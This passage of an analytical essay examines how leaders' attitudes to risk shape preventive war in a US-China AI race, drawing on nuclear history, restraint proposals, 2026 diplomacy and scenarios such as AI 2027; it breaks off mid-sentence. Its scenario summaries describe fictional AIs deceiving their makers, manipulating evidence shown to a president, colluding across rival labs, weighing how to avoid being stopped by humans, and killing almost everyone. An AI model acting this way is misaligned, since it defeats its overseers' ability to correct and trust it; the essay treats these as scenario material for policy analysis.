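Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack. He thought a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance much, since the United States would remain vastly stronger, and that a strike would probably only delay it. In the terms of the example above, catching up was not a realistic prospect for China, so the United States gave up little by holding back. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. They left open the option of striking if war with China broke out for another reason. China tested its first bomb on 16 October, less than three weeks before an American election in which the president was presenting himself as the safer candidate.

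The test also showed that the target list would have been poor. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium from a plant the analysts didn't think was ready. An attack on the suspected plutonium reactor would have carried most of the risks of war without stopping the test. A government that bombed a rival's largest known data centres could make the same mistake if the important work was happening elsewhere.

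### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000. They also counted serious plans to attack, so the study was not limited to leaders who went ahead. States were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider it, if they had recently fought the country developing it, if that country's government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign-policy interests. Fear of a particular enemy therefore seems to matter more than a general wish to preserve an advantage.

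Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Other attacks took place during wars already under way, such as the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's heavy-water supply in Norway, Iraq's raids on Iran's Bushehr reactor in the 1980s, and the American bombing of Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Apart from Germany, the targets were mostly weaker than their attackers, and none had nuclear weapons. Record (2004) describes the American "war on terrorism" as really a counterproliferation war, fought to stop hostile states and groups from getting weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 but has not attacked North Korea, which tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

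Fuhrmann and Kreps studied only targets without nuclear weapons, so their data cannot test whether such weapons prevent attacks on nuclear sites. North Korea could also have devastated Seoul with ordinary artillery, so its nuclear weapons may not explain why it wasn't attacked. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had a few bombs, but decided against it. The record is most useful for judging what a strong state might do to a weak one. It contains very little about two nuclear powers of roughly equal strength, which is the relevant comparison for the United States and China.

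Iran fits the usual pattern. In June 2025 Israel attacked its nuclear sites, air defences and scientists, and the United States then bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Both arguments for consolidation applied, because Iran had accumulated uranium close to weapons grade, and earlier Israeli attacks had left its air defences and its ally Hezbollah unusually weak. Iran responded to the American raid by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar, after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed within days.

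The Pentagon estimated that the raids had set Iran back by up to two years, but inspectors could no longer account for its most highly enriched uranium. In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, in a much larger campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time Iran fired missiles and drones across the Gulf, and some of the drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran's limited response in 2025 was therefore a poor predictor of how it would respond to a second attack.

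Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor led Saddam Hussein to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Bombing a rival's AI laboratories might similarly lead the rival to turn a commercial programme into a military one.

### Making restraint believable

A frontrunner that intends to hold back must convince the laggard of this, or the laggard may attack anyway. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could do so. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even if powerful AI would make that easy. They call what the laggard fears "trampling", and stress that the aim is to protect the United States from a preventive war, not to benefit its adversaries.

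They identify two main obstacles. The first, the power-shift problem, is a severe form of the commitment problem. A fine that looks enormous today may be trivial after AI has multiplied the American economy, and other countries may have no means left to punish a broken promise. The second, the type-shift problem, is that intentions change. A new president may be more aggressive, or the same president may become so once domination is within reach.

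A costly signal is an action whose expense makes a statement of intent more believable. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Signal | When the frontrunner pays | Example | Would it restrain an aggressive frontrunner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | only if it breaks its promise | a public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | if the penalty exceeds the gain from trampling |
| Sunk cost | now, whatever it does later | money spent on making AI systems follow the pledge | no |
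| Installment cost | later, whatever it does | continued spending on that research | no |
| Reducible cost | now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | assets that a third party holds in escrow | if the assets are worth more than trampling |

Sunk costs cannot show that the frontrunner will restrain itself, because an aggressive leader would spend more than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war. Suppose the frontrunner would lose 20 in such a war, and dominating the laggard is worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained leader would spend up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive leader would spend up to 70, because avoiding the war also gives him the chance to dominate his rival. Any expense large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the restrained one too.

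Tying hands works differently because only a leader who breaks the promise incurs a penalty. In this example a penalty of 50 is enough to restrain even the aggressive leader, so the laggard doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces. But Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone could impose such a large penalty, because American voters may not mind if their government breaks a promise to an adversary and gains from it.

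They also model the type-shift problem, in which a restrained leader may turn aggressive. If the laggard would lose c in a war and V if trampled, it attacks when it puts the chance of such a shift above c/V. With c at 20 and V at 100, the threshold is 20 per cent. Patell and Guest present this as a way that tying hands can fail, but in their model the penalty is already large enough to restrain an aggressive leader, so a leader who became aggressive would still keep the promise. The danger is that a later leader will value domination so highly that the penalty is no longer enough.

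The 20 per cent threshold also depends on the laggard being risk-neutral. Suppose the laggard's leader scores peace at 100, a preventive war at 80 and trampling at 0. A risk-averse leader with square-root utility attacks when the chance of trampling is above 11 per cent, while a risk-acceptant leader with squared utility attacks only when it is above 36 per cent. Cautious rivals therefore need the most reassurance, as long as they believe that a preventive war would have a limited and fairly certain cost.

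Uncertainty makes it easier for the frontrunner to reassure the laggard. Suppose a risk-neutral laggard thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get it first. The laggard will then stay at peace unless it thinks there is more than a 67 per cent chance that the United States would trample it. Chinese leaders may well have such doubts. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans about the approach behind today's large language models. Patell and Guest add that a laggard that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

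Their near-term proposals include:

- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI models should behave;
- appointing officials with a record of restraint;
- ending the waivers that let the Pentagon hide some secret weapons programmes from most of Congress;
- giving Congress more control over the use of force.

Changing the law on war powers would need careful drafting. One past bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, and an AI-run first strike might meet neither condition. Patell and Guest point out that the Trump administration did not think it needed congressional approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran, which it justified partly as the defence of another country. A president could justify an AI-enabled attack on behalf of an ally in the same way. New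 rules for AI-derived weapons might also alarm the laggard by suggesting that such weapons were close.

### Removing the option

A more ambitious approach is to make trampling impossible, or nearly so. Patell and Guest call such a measure a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or systems that would refuse to use them even if the government asked.

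The laggard would then have to believe that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed. Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and proving that there are no hidden data centres would require intrusive inspections. Even a model that kept within these limits might contribute to research that later produced a weapon, or help build a successor without them.

Other proposals apply to hardware and weapons. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. "Active shields" would be weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. Both sides would have reasons to trick such a weapon, the owner by faking an attack and the enemy by hiding one. A missile that disables itself on entering a particular country's airspace would be easier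 to trust because it only has to detect its own location.

Patell and Guest accept that these ideas are far outside normal policy and that the United States may be right to reject them. A foreclosure guarantee would address both the power-shift and type-shift problems, since a future president could not use an option that no longer existed. But a more complete guarantee requires the frontrunner to give up more military power and secrecy while it is still strong enough to refuse.

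### Mutual restraint or riding out the transition

Two proposals from RAND are much less demanding. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also suggests better intelligence about AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and a broad effort to make society resilient to cyberattacks, engineered diseases and other dangers. He calls the combination "Resilient Equilibrium".

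Such a promise could be useful even if the laggard only partly believes it. In the example that ends the discussion of laggards, a risk-neutral leader went to war because there was a 30 per cent chance that a new monopolist would attack. If a promise and some visible restraint reduced that chance below about 17 per cent, the leader would wait instead.

Mazarr's proposal depends more on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. In that case, no single moment would give either side complete dominance, and a broken promise would not be fatal. He admits that a single dramatic threshold could change this. The elements of his proposal are also in some tension, because if both governments invest heavily to avoid falling behind, each may see the other's investment as an attempt to get ahead.

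Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy depends less on the rival's promises. It calls for resilient American AI and ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Its aim, rather than to win the race or slow it down, is to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep as many options as possible for later.

The two proposals overlap considerably, since Mazarr also considers resilience the most important part of his. They differ mainly in how they address the laggard's fears. Rideout protects the United States if China refuses to cooperate, and could work even if progress is sudden. But China might feel more threatened if it could no longer disrupt American AI, and Rideout by itself does not limit what the United States would do with its lead. Mazarr tries to address that fear directly, but with a promise that is weakest when the shift in power is large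 and fast. The United States could adopt both, and it would probably be sensible to offer the promise before completing the defences, while China can still punish a breach to some extent.

### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

The American government's language has mostly favoured consolidation. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Trump as saying that the United States started the AI race and is going to win it. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes American policy as maximum acceleration combined with denying China access to chips.

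Its conduct has been less consistent. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is powerful but not its best, to approved Chinese customers. A government determined to preserve every month of its lead would not have done that. The decision seems to have had little effect so far. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (August 2026) reports that Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its August 2026 forecast.

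Chinese leaders did not appear desperate early in the year. Mazarr wrote that most reports on official thinking in China described a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He also thought American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. Leaders who hold these beliefs have little reason to gamble, whatever their attitudes toward risk.

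After Trump met Xi in September, the American government announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026). The different names may only reflect taste, but they could also mean that Beijing is less convinced that superintelligence is the issue.

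Trump did not treat the dialogue as a reason to slow down. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). Also on 29 September, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The voluntary accord might make accidents less likely, but it concerns how companies behave, not what the American government would do to China if it had a decisive advantage.

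On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). Patell and Guest suggest that adversaries will judge a country's restraint partly by the people it appoints. Chinese officials could interpret Clayton's appointment in more than one way, because he is well placed to understand a rival's fears but also oversees the agencies that would help plan covert action against the rival's AI programme.

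By Patell and Guest's standards, the dialogue is mostly cheap talk, because neither government loses much by breaking its word. They still think regular meetings help somewhat with the type-shift problem, since each one gives evidence of what the other side currently wants. The incident channel could be more useful in the short term. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by mistake, Chinese leaders could use the channel to ask whether the break-in was an attack before deciding how to respond.

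## How published AI scenarios write in leaders' attitudes to risk

No president or general secretary has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival over AI. People who want to picture that decision, including some in high office, often turn to written scenarios. Vice President JD Vance has read the best-known one, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A scenario writer has to decide what each leader does in a crisis, and that choice implies something about the leader's attitude to risk, even if the writer never thought about it.

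### Four questions for any scenario

A reader can usually work out what the writer has assumed by asking:

- What does the leader take as the reference point: today's position, parity, primacy or bare survival?
- Which options does the leader have?
- What odds does the leader believe?
- What attitude to risk would make the written choice follow?

Writers rarely state a leader's attitude to risk, and they can easily obscure it by changing the odds the leader is given. Suppose a novelist needs a president to order an attack that has a 30 per cent chance of working. If the generals report 30 per cent and the president attacks anyway, he looks like a gambler. If they wrongly report 80 per cent, he looks sensible. The attack is equally likely to fail in both versions, but the second explains his decision by a false belief rather than a willingness to take risks.

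It also helps to ask where the choice came from. The writer may have argued for it, borrowed it from a theory about how states behave, or needed it to keep the story going. (A war that wrecks the world's chip factories in the second chapter makes for a short book about superintelligence.)

### *AI 2027* before the endings divide

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In October 2027 a committee of company and government officials hears that OpenBrain's best AI may be working against its makers. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down in one ending and 6–4 to carry on in the other. Officials discuss war several times, but the two countries never fight one.

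By the middle of 2026 in the story, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power and is six months behind. Some Communist Party members talk of blockading or invading Taiwan. The General Secretary instead begins to nationalise Chinese AI research, while his spies plan to steal OpenBrain's model. They will probably get only one chance, so they must either steal the current model or wait for a better one that may be more closely guarded. They wait, and steal a better model in February 2027. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little immediate damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

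By August 2027 AI is speeding up research 25-fold in America and tenfold in China. Hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips, while doves suggest another theft, perhaps by physically infiltrating a data centre. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. China also seeks an arms-control treaty, but American diplomats aren't interested.

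Up to this point, neither leader needs to be risk-seeking. Both have less dangerous options than war, and theft has already worked once. As the earlier example showed, even a risk-averse leader might order a deniable cyberattack while refusing to fight. Kokotajlo and colleagues give fairly good reasons for most of these choices.

The delay over Taiwan is harder to defend, because an attack on the chip supply would hurt America less the longer China waits. In the story, the world's AI computing power roughly doubles each year. If America had received no new chips after the middle of 2026, it would have ended 2027 with only about a third of the computing power it would otherwise have had. A cutoff in August 2027 would have left it with about four-fifths. The General Secretary's best opportunity to attack therefore comes before he is badly frightened. A more risk-acceptant leader might have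 invaded in 2026, and then neither ending could have happened on schedule. The General Secretary relies on theft instead, as a more cautious leader probably would have too.

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a reader's alternative, includes that early invasion. China cannot keep up using older and smuggled chips, so it brings forward its plans for Taiwan by a year or two and invades in late 2026. Taiwanese engineers destroy their own chip factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. In this version, the American government badly wants to stay out of a war and many of its politicians care little about Taiwan, so even a fairly cautious Chinese leader who knew this might invade. The two stories may therefore differ more in the American response that China expects than in the Chinese leader's temperament.

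### Why China does nothing in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down its suspect AI and goes back to a weaker but safer design. By December 2027, America and China have AIs of similar ability. But the American president has used emergency powers to give OpenBrain half of the world's AI computing power, five times as much as China's DeepCent has. China fears falling permanently behind. It was already preparing to invade Taiwan, and now it wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if America refuses.

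Diplomats discuss war, a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. The two governments do nothing, because neither wants to appear to give in and neither believes that inspection technology can guarantee the other's honesty.

These reasons explain why there is no treaty, but not why there is no war. China is level with America, expects to fall far behind soon, and has no reliable promise about how America will use its lead. These are close to the conditions under which the commitment problem makes an attack most tempting. In a note on China's threat of war, Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a report that applies the logic of mutual assured destruction to AGI. The threat therefore comes from a theory, but they give much less support for China's decision not to carry it out.

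A reader could explain the Chinese leaders' restraint by assuming they think that second place is tolerable and that war with a nuclear power would probably end in disaster. Risk-averse and risk-neutral leaders would then both hold back. But in the story, AIs in both countries spend years planning a bloodless coup that removes China's government around 2030. A General Secretary who foresaw this would score waiting at close to 0, and almost any chance of winning a war would then look better. This explanation therefore requires him to be mistaken about what will happen if he waits.

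Making him more cautious could therefore change the ending or leave it as it is. If he thinks second place is safe, he does nothing and the ending stays the same. If he worries mainly about losing his regime, he may decide that waiting is more dangerous than acting. A more risk-acceptant leader who gives a war a one-in-three chance of success probably invades Taiwan even if second place looks tolerable, and a war in early 2028 then replaces the treaty that the two countries sign in July.

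The team's later work makes China's patience harder to explain. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China about 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. The team expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027, even allowing for smuggling and Chinese production, and thought Washington could tighten export controls further. Chinese leaders who believed these figures would not expect to catch up by waiting.

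### Why the president chooses "We win, they lose"

In February 2028 the American president asks for strategic advice from OpenBrain's AI, which is now better than human experts at nearly everything. It describes three options: hold back and let China get ahead, race until America can crush China, or make a deal. It warns that China might respond to a race with war, possibly nuclear war, and that China is already making vague threats. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China has to take against them, are slowing Chinese progress by 40 per cent.

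The president decides to race. He reasons that China may not go to war and that, if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. His judgment of the odds hides an attitude to risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an immediate deal is worth 70 to the president, a race without a war 100, a war that ends in a deal 60, and a nuclear war 0. The table gives the certainty equivalent of racing for each type of leader, using the same square-root and squared utilities as before.

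| What the president believes | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-acceptant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent chance of war, and one war in four goes nuclear | 84, so he races | 89, so he races | 92, so he races |
| 50 per cent chance of war, and one war in two goes nuclear | 48, so he makes a deal | 65, so he makes a deal | 77, so he races |

Any president would race under the first set of beliefs, but only a risk-acceptant one would under the second. The story never states what odds the president thinks he faces, so he could have an ordinary attitude to risk and optimistic beliefs, or be risk-acceptant with realistic beliefs.

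A more cautious president with the second set of beliefs would change the ending, because he would try for a deal in February, two months before superintelligence arrives, and people would have to do most of the negotiating. A more risk-acceptant president would race, as the president in the scenario does, and the ending would stay the same.

Kokotajlo and colleagues cite the investor Marc Andreessen, who proposed the president's slogan as a strategy for AI, as its source. His remark shows that people with influence in Washington use such language. It is much weaker evidence of what a president would do after a trusted adviser had warned him of nuclear war. The choice also helps the plot, because a deal in February would have removed the need for the strangest part of the story.

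In July, China's AI secretly betrays its makers and bargains with the American one. The two AIs agree to design a third AI, mainly to enforce their treaty, and hardware that can run only that AI. Once enough chips on both sides comply with the treaty, neither country can easily break it. This solves the commitment problem, which the human diplomats had failed to solve. The AIs' treaty allows the leaders to avoid war without either having to become more cautious.

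### What the leaders do in the race ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain keeps using its suspect AI, which designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to its designer and not to people. By November 2027 China is three months behind. The General Secretary understands that American AI could soon bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have made him fear losing control of AI altogether. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most of the American public wants talks, but OpenBrain's leaders argue that the president shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

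The president probably doesn't think he is taking much of a gamble, because Agent-5 has arranged the evidence to make it look safe. That would explain why he is less cautious than prospect theory might lead us to expect of a leader who thinks he is ahead. The scenario has again changed a leader's odds but not his attitude to risk.

Vance gave a different reason for racing in a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. Asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. He was worried about losing, whereas the president in the story is pleased to be winning. A president with Vance's worry would have more reason to accept the General Secretary's offer if inspectors could check compliance.

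A more cautious president might therefore take the concessions. Whether this would save anyone depends on the terms, because OpenBrain is already using Agent-5, and a pause on training new models would leave it in place. A more risk-acceptant president refuses, as happens in the scenario. The General Secretary's behaviour is again the hardest to explain. He has offered almost everything, the Americans have turned him down, and he expects that they will be able to overthrow him. A risk-acceptant leader in his position might well attack, and so might a cautious one.

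China's leader would have even more reason to attack if he knew what Agent-5 could build. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest in a note that it might design undersea drones to follow enemy nuclear submarines and destroy them all at once. China would then stand to lose its nuclear deterrent as well as the AI race. In the scenario, the American and Chinese AIs instead make a deal in 2029, and in 2030 the AI they created to enforce it kills almost everyone.

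*AI 2027* discusses risk most carefully in the case of Agent-5, an AI. A note explains that Agent-5 prefers reliability to speed because starting to settle space a few years later would lose it only a tiny part of the resources it could eventually reach, while a rash move might let humans stop it for good. Even a risk-neutral AI would wait if delay lost it a thousandth of those resources and haste added more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing them all. *AI 2027* should have included a similar explanation of how the General Secretary and the president weigh risk.

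### The authors' defence

Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply that this asks too much of a story. They call the scenario one of many possible futures and admit that much of it is guesswork. They describe it as roughly their mode, the single most likely path, and don't endorse many of the choices its leaders make. They explored other branches while writing and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. A story has to follow one path, so a peaceful choice in the scenario does not mean that real leaders would choose peace.

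This is a good defence, and arithmetic supports it. Officials seriously raise the possibility of war about four times on the path to the slowdown ending. If each occasion had an independent 10 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war would be about 34 per cent, but the most likely path would still contain none. Anyone who cites *AI 2027* as evidence that China would back down has therefore misread it.

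But the defence works better for the race ending than for the slowdown ending. AI 2027 says the race ending came from repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular result. The slowdown ending was written to show a more hopeful outcome as well, and a note adds that this was harder because it meant reaching a good result from a difficult situation. A major war in December 2027 would probably have prevented that result, so China seems to do nothing at least partly because the plot needed it. Since AI 2027 states that its goal is predictive accuracy and calls even the slowdown ending a forecast, it is fair to ask for a better reason for China's inaction.

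Chinese leaders might also hold back because they don't share the scenario writers' view of AI. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* notes that the scenario has Beijing recognizing the importance of AGI by mid-2026, but finds ambiguous evidence on whether it has. If China's leaders see AI as the gradual competition that Mazarr described, peace would follow from that belief, and the scenario's frightened General Secretary would be a poor model for studying them.

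### Survival as the stake in *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is an argument with few characters, but it still includes a leader's choice. He thinks that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival is at stake in the race. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, this is partly because a Chinese victory might produce a stable global totalitarian regime.

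The American reference point is primacy, and the value of losing is close to 0. Under these assumptions, as with the earlier leader who scored decline at 0, temperament makes almost no difference, and every president races. The choice to race is therefore little evidence of a president's attitude to risk, because the stakes would lead almost any president to make it. The president's decision of February 2028 was similarly uninformative, but because of the odds.

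Aschenbrenner sees similar stakes for China. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes an interview in which Aschenbrenner said that the survival of both liberal democracy and the Chinese Communist Party was in question. If Chinese leaders agree, they too will score defeat at 0 and compare only their chances of survival. A leader who thinks that China has a 30 per cent chance of catching up and that an attack has a 20 per cent chance of success will wait. If the chance of catching up falls to 10 per cent, he will attack, however cautious he is. Aschenbrenner insists that China is still in the race, which helps to explain why it might not attack yet, but this reason weakens as America pulls further ahead.

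A more cautious leader changes the outcome only if some available option falls between victory and ruin. Suppose America and China could make a deal worth 50 to the president, while racing gives him a 60 per cent chance of 100 and otherwise 0. The risk-neutral and risk-acceptant presidents race. The risk-averse president values the race no more than a guaranteed 36, so he takes the deal.

Many advocates of a race leave out that deal. *The Manhattan Trap* summarises their position as holding that the military stakes make a race inevitable and that trying to cooperate may be dangerously naive. If cooperation isn't among the options, the reader never sees a cautious president choose it. The case for racing therefore depends on two claims, that second place is worth nothing and that no deal would hold. Fearon's argument about nuclear-armed laggards challenges the first, but the commitment problem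 gives the second some support.

*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a different complaint, that his narrative is performative and makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Prospect theory suggests how, since leaders who expect primacy will fight at much worse odds than leaders who have accepted decline. Essays that persuade leaders on both sides that they are entitled to win could make both readier to gamble. Nobody has shown that Aschenbrenner's essays had this effect on a head of government, and even if they did, his warning could still be correct.

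### Attacks to avoid certain defeat

*Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025) treats an attack as one of the main possible results of a race. It assumes that states fail to cooperate and that AI can provide an overwhelming strategic advantage. One superpower may then dominate the world, a trailing superpower may attack because it faces imminent defeat, or people may lose control of powerful AI.

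The trailing leader's reference point is national survival or independence, the main options are to attack or submit, and defeat looks almost certain. If defeat is worth 0, temperament again makes no difference, but a small change in that value is enough to make temperament decide whether there is a war. Suppose submission is worth 20, because the state keeps its territory and some self-government, while an attack leads to victory, worth 100, or disaster, worth 0. The risk-averse leader attacks only if the chance of success is above 45 per cent, the risk-neutral leader if it is above 20 per cent, and the risk-acceptant leader if it is above 4 per cent.

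The paper takes the attack from the theory of preventive war. The plot doesn't need the attack, since the paper presents several outcomes side by side, which is a more honest way to handle an uncertain choice than a single story. The weak point is the phrase "imminent defeat", because it fixes both the odds and the stakes before the leader chooses.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes such beliefs to only some of those involved. It predicts that some will treat AI as a winner-take-all contest in which coming second means utter subordination, while others will expect much less from the technology. It warns that the evidence may settle the disagreement only after relations between states have broken down. Two equally cautious leaders could behave in opposite ways if they accepted different doctrines.

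RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) sketches eight futures, which differ mainly in how centralised AGI development is and which countries or groups gain from it. This is sensible for comparing results, but a leader's attitude to risk could decide which future comes about. A centralised American programme leads to lasting American advantage only if China does not stop it first. America keeps its advantage if China's leader can accept second place, but the same programme could lead to sabotage or war if that leader is more risk-acceptant, or just as cautious but convinced that second place means ruin. Using these futures to judge the danger of war therefore requires added assumptions about how leaders see risk and second place.

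### Scenarios of 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published a scenario in which the leaders choose differently. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, verified by inspections, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040 (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). According to Axios, the plan also calls for more transparency from AI companies and for spreading power across more companies and countries.

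Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan as a wish list, not another prediction, so it only has to show that leaders should make the deal, not that they would. Whether a president would sign depends partly on his attitude to risk. Suppose racing has an even chance of an outcome worth 100 or 0, for an average of 50, and the deal is worth 60 if China keeps it and 0 if China cheats. If the chance of cheating is 20 per cent, the deal is worth 48 on average and a risk-neutral president races. If inspections cut that chance to 5 per cent, the deal is worth 57 on average and he signs. A risk-averse president signs in both cases, and a risk-acceptant one races in both.

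Verification therefore matters most for leaders with moderate attitudes to risk. Plan A could fail at the start if either country had a risk-acceptant leader who thought he had a fair chance of winning. Better inspections would not persuade him, but he might change his mind if he came to think his chances were lower.

*2028* (2026), a policy paper from the AI company Anthropic, presents two scenarios for global AI leadership. Anthropic considers it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and says they have only a limited time to set the conditions of the competition. The reference point is again American primacy, and the short deadline makes delay look damaging to any president. But the same deadline would worry a Chinese leader. A policy of staying ahead may work as intended if he can tolerate second place, but if he is more risk-acceptant,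 or expects second place to be disastrous, it may give him a reason to act before the lead becomes permanent.

*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post, imagines a war over Taiwan joining those over Ukraine and Iran. The post points out that commitments in Europe and the Middle East constrain the United States, which has moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf. These conditions would give China's leaders better odds without any change in their attitude to risk.

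Suppose the present situation over Taiwan is worth 60 to China's leader, a successful invasion 100 and a failed one 0. A risk-neutral leader invades if the chance of success is above 60 per cent, a risk-averse one if it is above 77 per cent, and a risk-acceptant one if it is above 36 per cent. If America's other wars raise the chance from 50 to 65 per cent, only the risk-neutral leader's decision changes. The risk-averse leader still waits, and the risk-acceptant leader would already have invaded at 50 per cent.

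A leader's decision to invade Taiwan may have little to do with AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war could come before AGI, citing China's military build-up, its specialised invasion barges and its increasingly frequent exercises around the island. An invasion launched for older reasons could still change the AI race.

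## How formal models and exercises treat leaders' attitudes to risk

A model or an exercise can cover many paths, while a scenario follows a few leaders along one. A researcher can change one assumption in a model, or give the same crisis to a new group of players, and see whether the outcome changes. Researchers could vary leaders' attitudes to risk this way, but in work on AI races they have mostly varied other things.

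Assuming that leaders are risk-neutral can determine whether a model predicts a race. Suppose mutual restraint over AGI is worth 50 to a leader for certain, while racing gives a 50 per cent chance of 100, a 40 per cent chance of 20 and a 10 per cent chance of 0. Racing is worth 58 on average, so a risk-neutral leader races. A leader with square-root utility holds back, because racing gives an expected utility of 6.79 and restraint gives 7.07.

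Modellers can make attitude to risk a parameter and vary it, but they more often assume risk neutrality or build the attitude into the payoffs. The cautious leader in this example values the race the same as a certain 46, so a modeller could enter the race as 46. That is legitimate, since payoffs in game theory are normally utilities that already reflect each player's attitude to risk. But the figure doesn't show the reason for the leader's choice, because a risk-neutral leader who expected a 35 per cent chance of 100 and a 55 per cent chance of 20 would also value the race at 46.

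### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries that simultaneously choose, once, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control over AI and conflict between great powers.

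Accelerating against a careful rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses it c. If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c exceeds the gain, they are in a coordination game, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

The countries compare average payoffs, which makes them risk-neutral if A and B measure something like wealth. But Abraham and colleagues describe A as already discounted and "adjusted for uncertainty", so A may include some caution. They list eleven ways to extend or alter the model, none of which involves leaders' attitudes to risk.

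But leaders' attitudes to risk can determine which of the two games their countries are playing. In this example, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 per cent. Instead of a fixed cost, acceleration by either country now brings a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Average payoff | Average square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | baseline | 60 | 7.24 |
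| accelerated | baseline | 64.6 | 7.09 |
| baseline | accelerated | 37.4 | 5.21 |
| accelerated | accelerated | 51 | 6.15 |

Two risk-neutral leaders are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating whether the other accelerates or holds back. Two risk-averse leaders with square-root utility are in a coordination game, because each prefers to hold back if the other does. Inspections that reassured both sides might be enough to get the risk-averse pair to hold back, but the risk-neutral pair would also need a penalty for cheating.

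Abraham and colleagues also let the race run for many rounds, during which the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. If p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and each country keeps to one pace throughout, mutual caution is stable when

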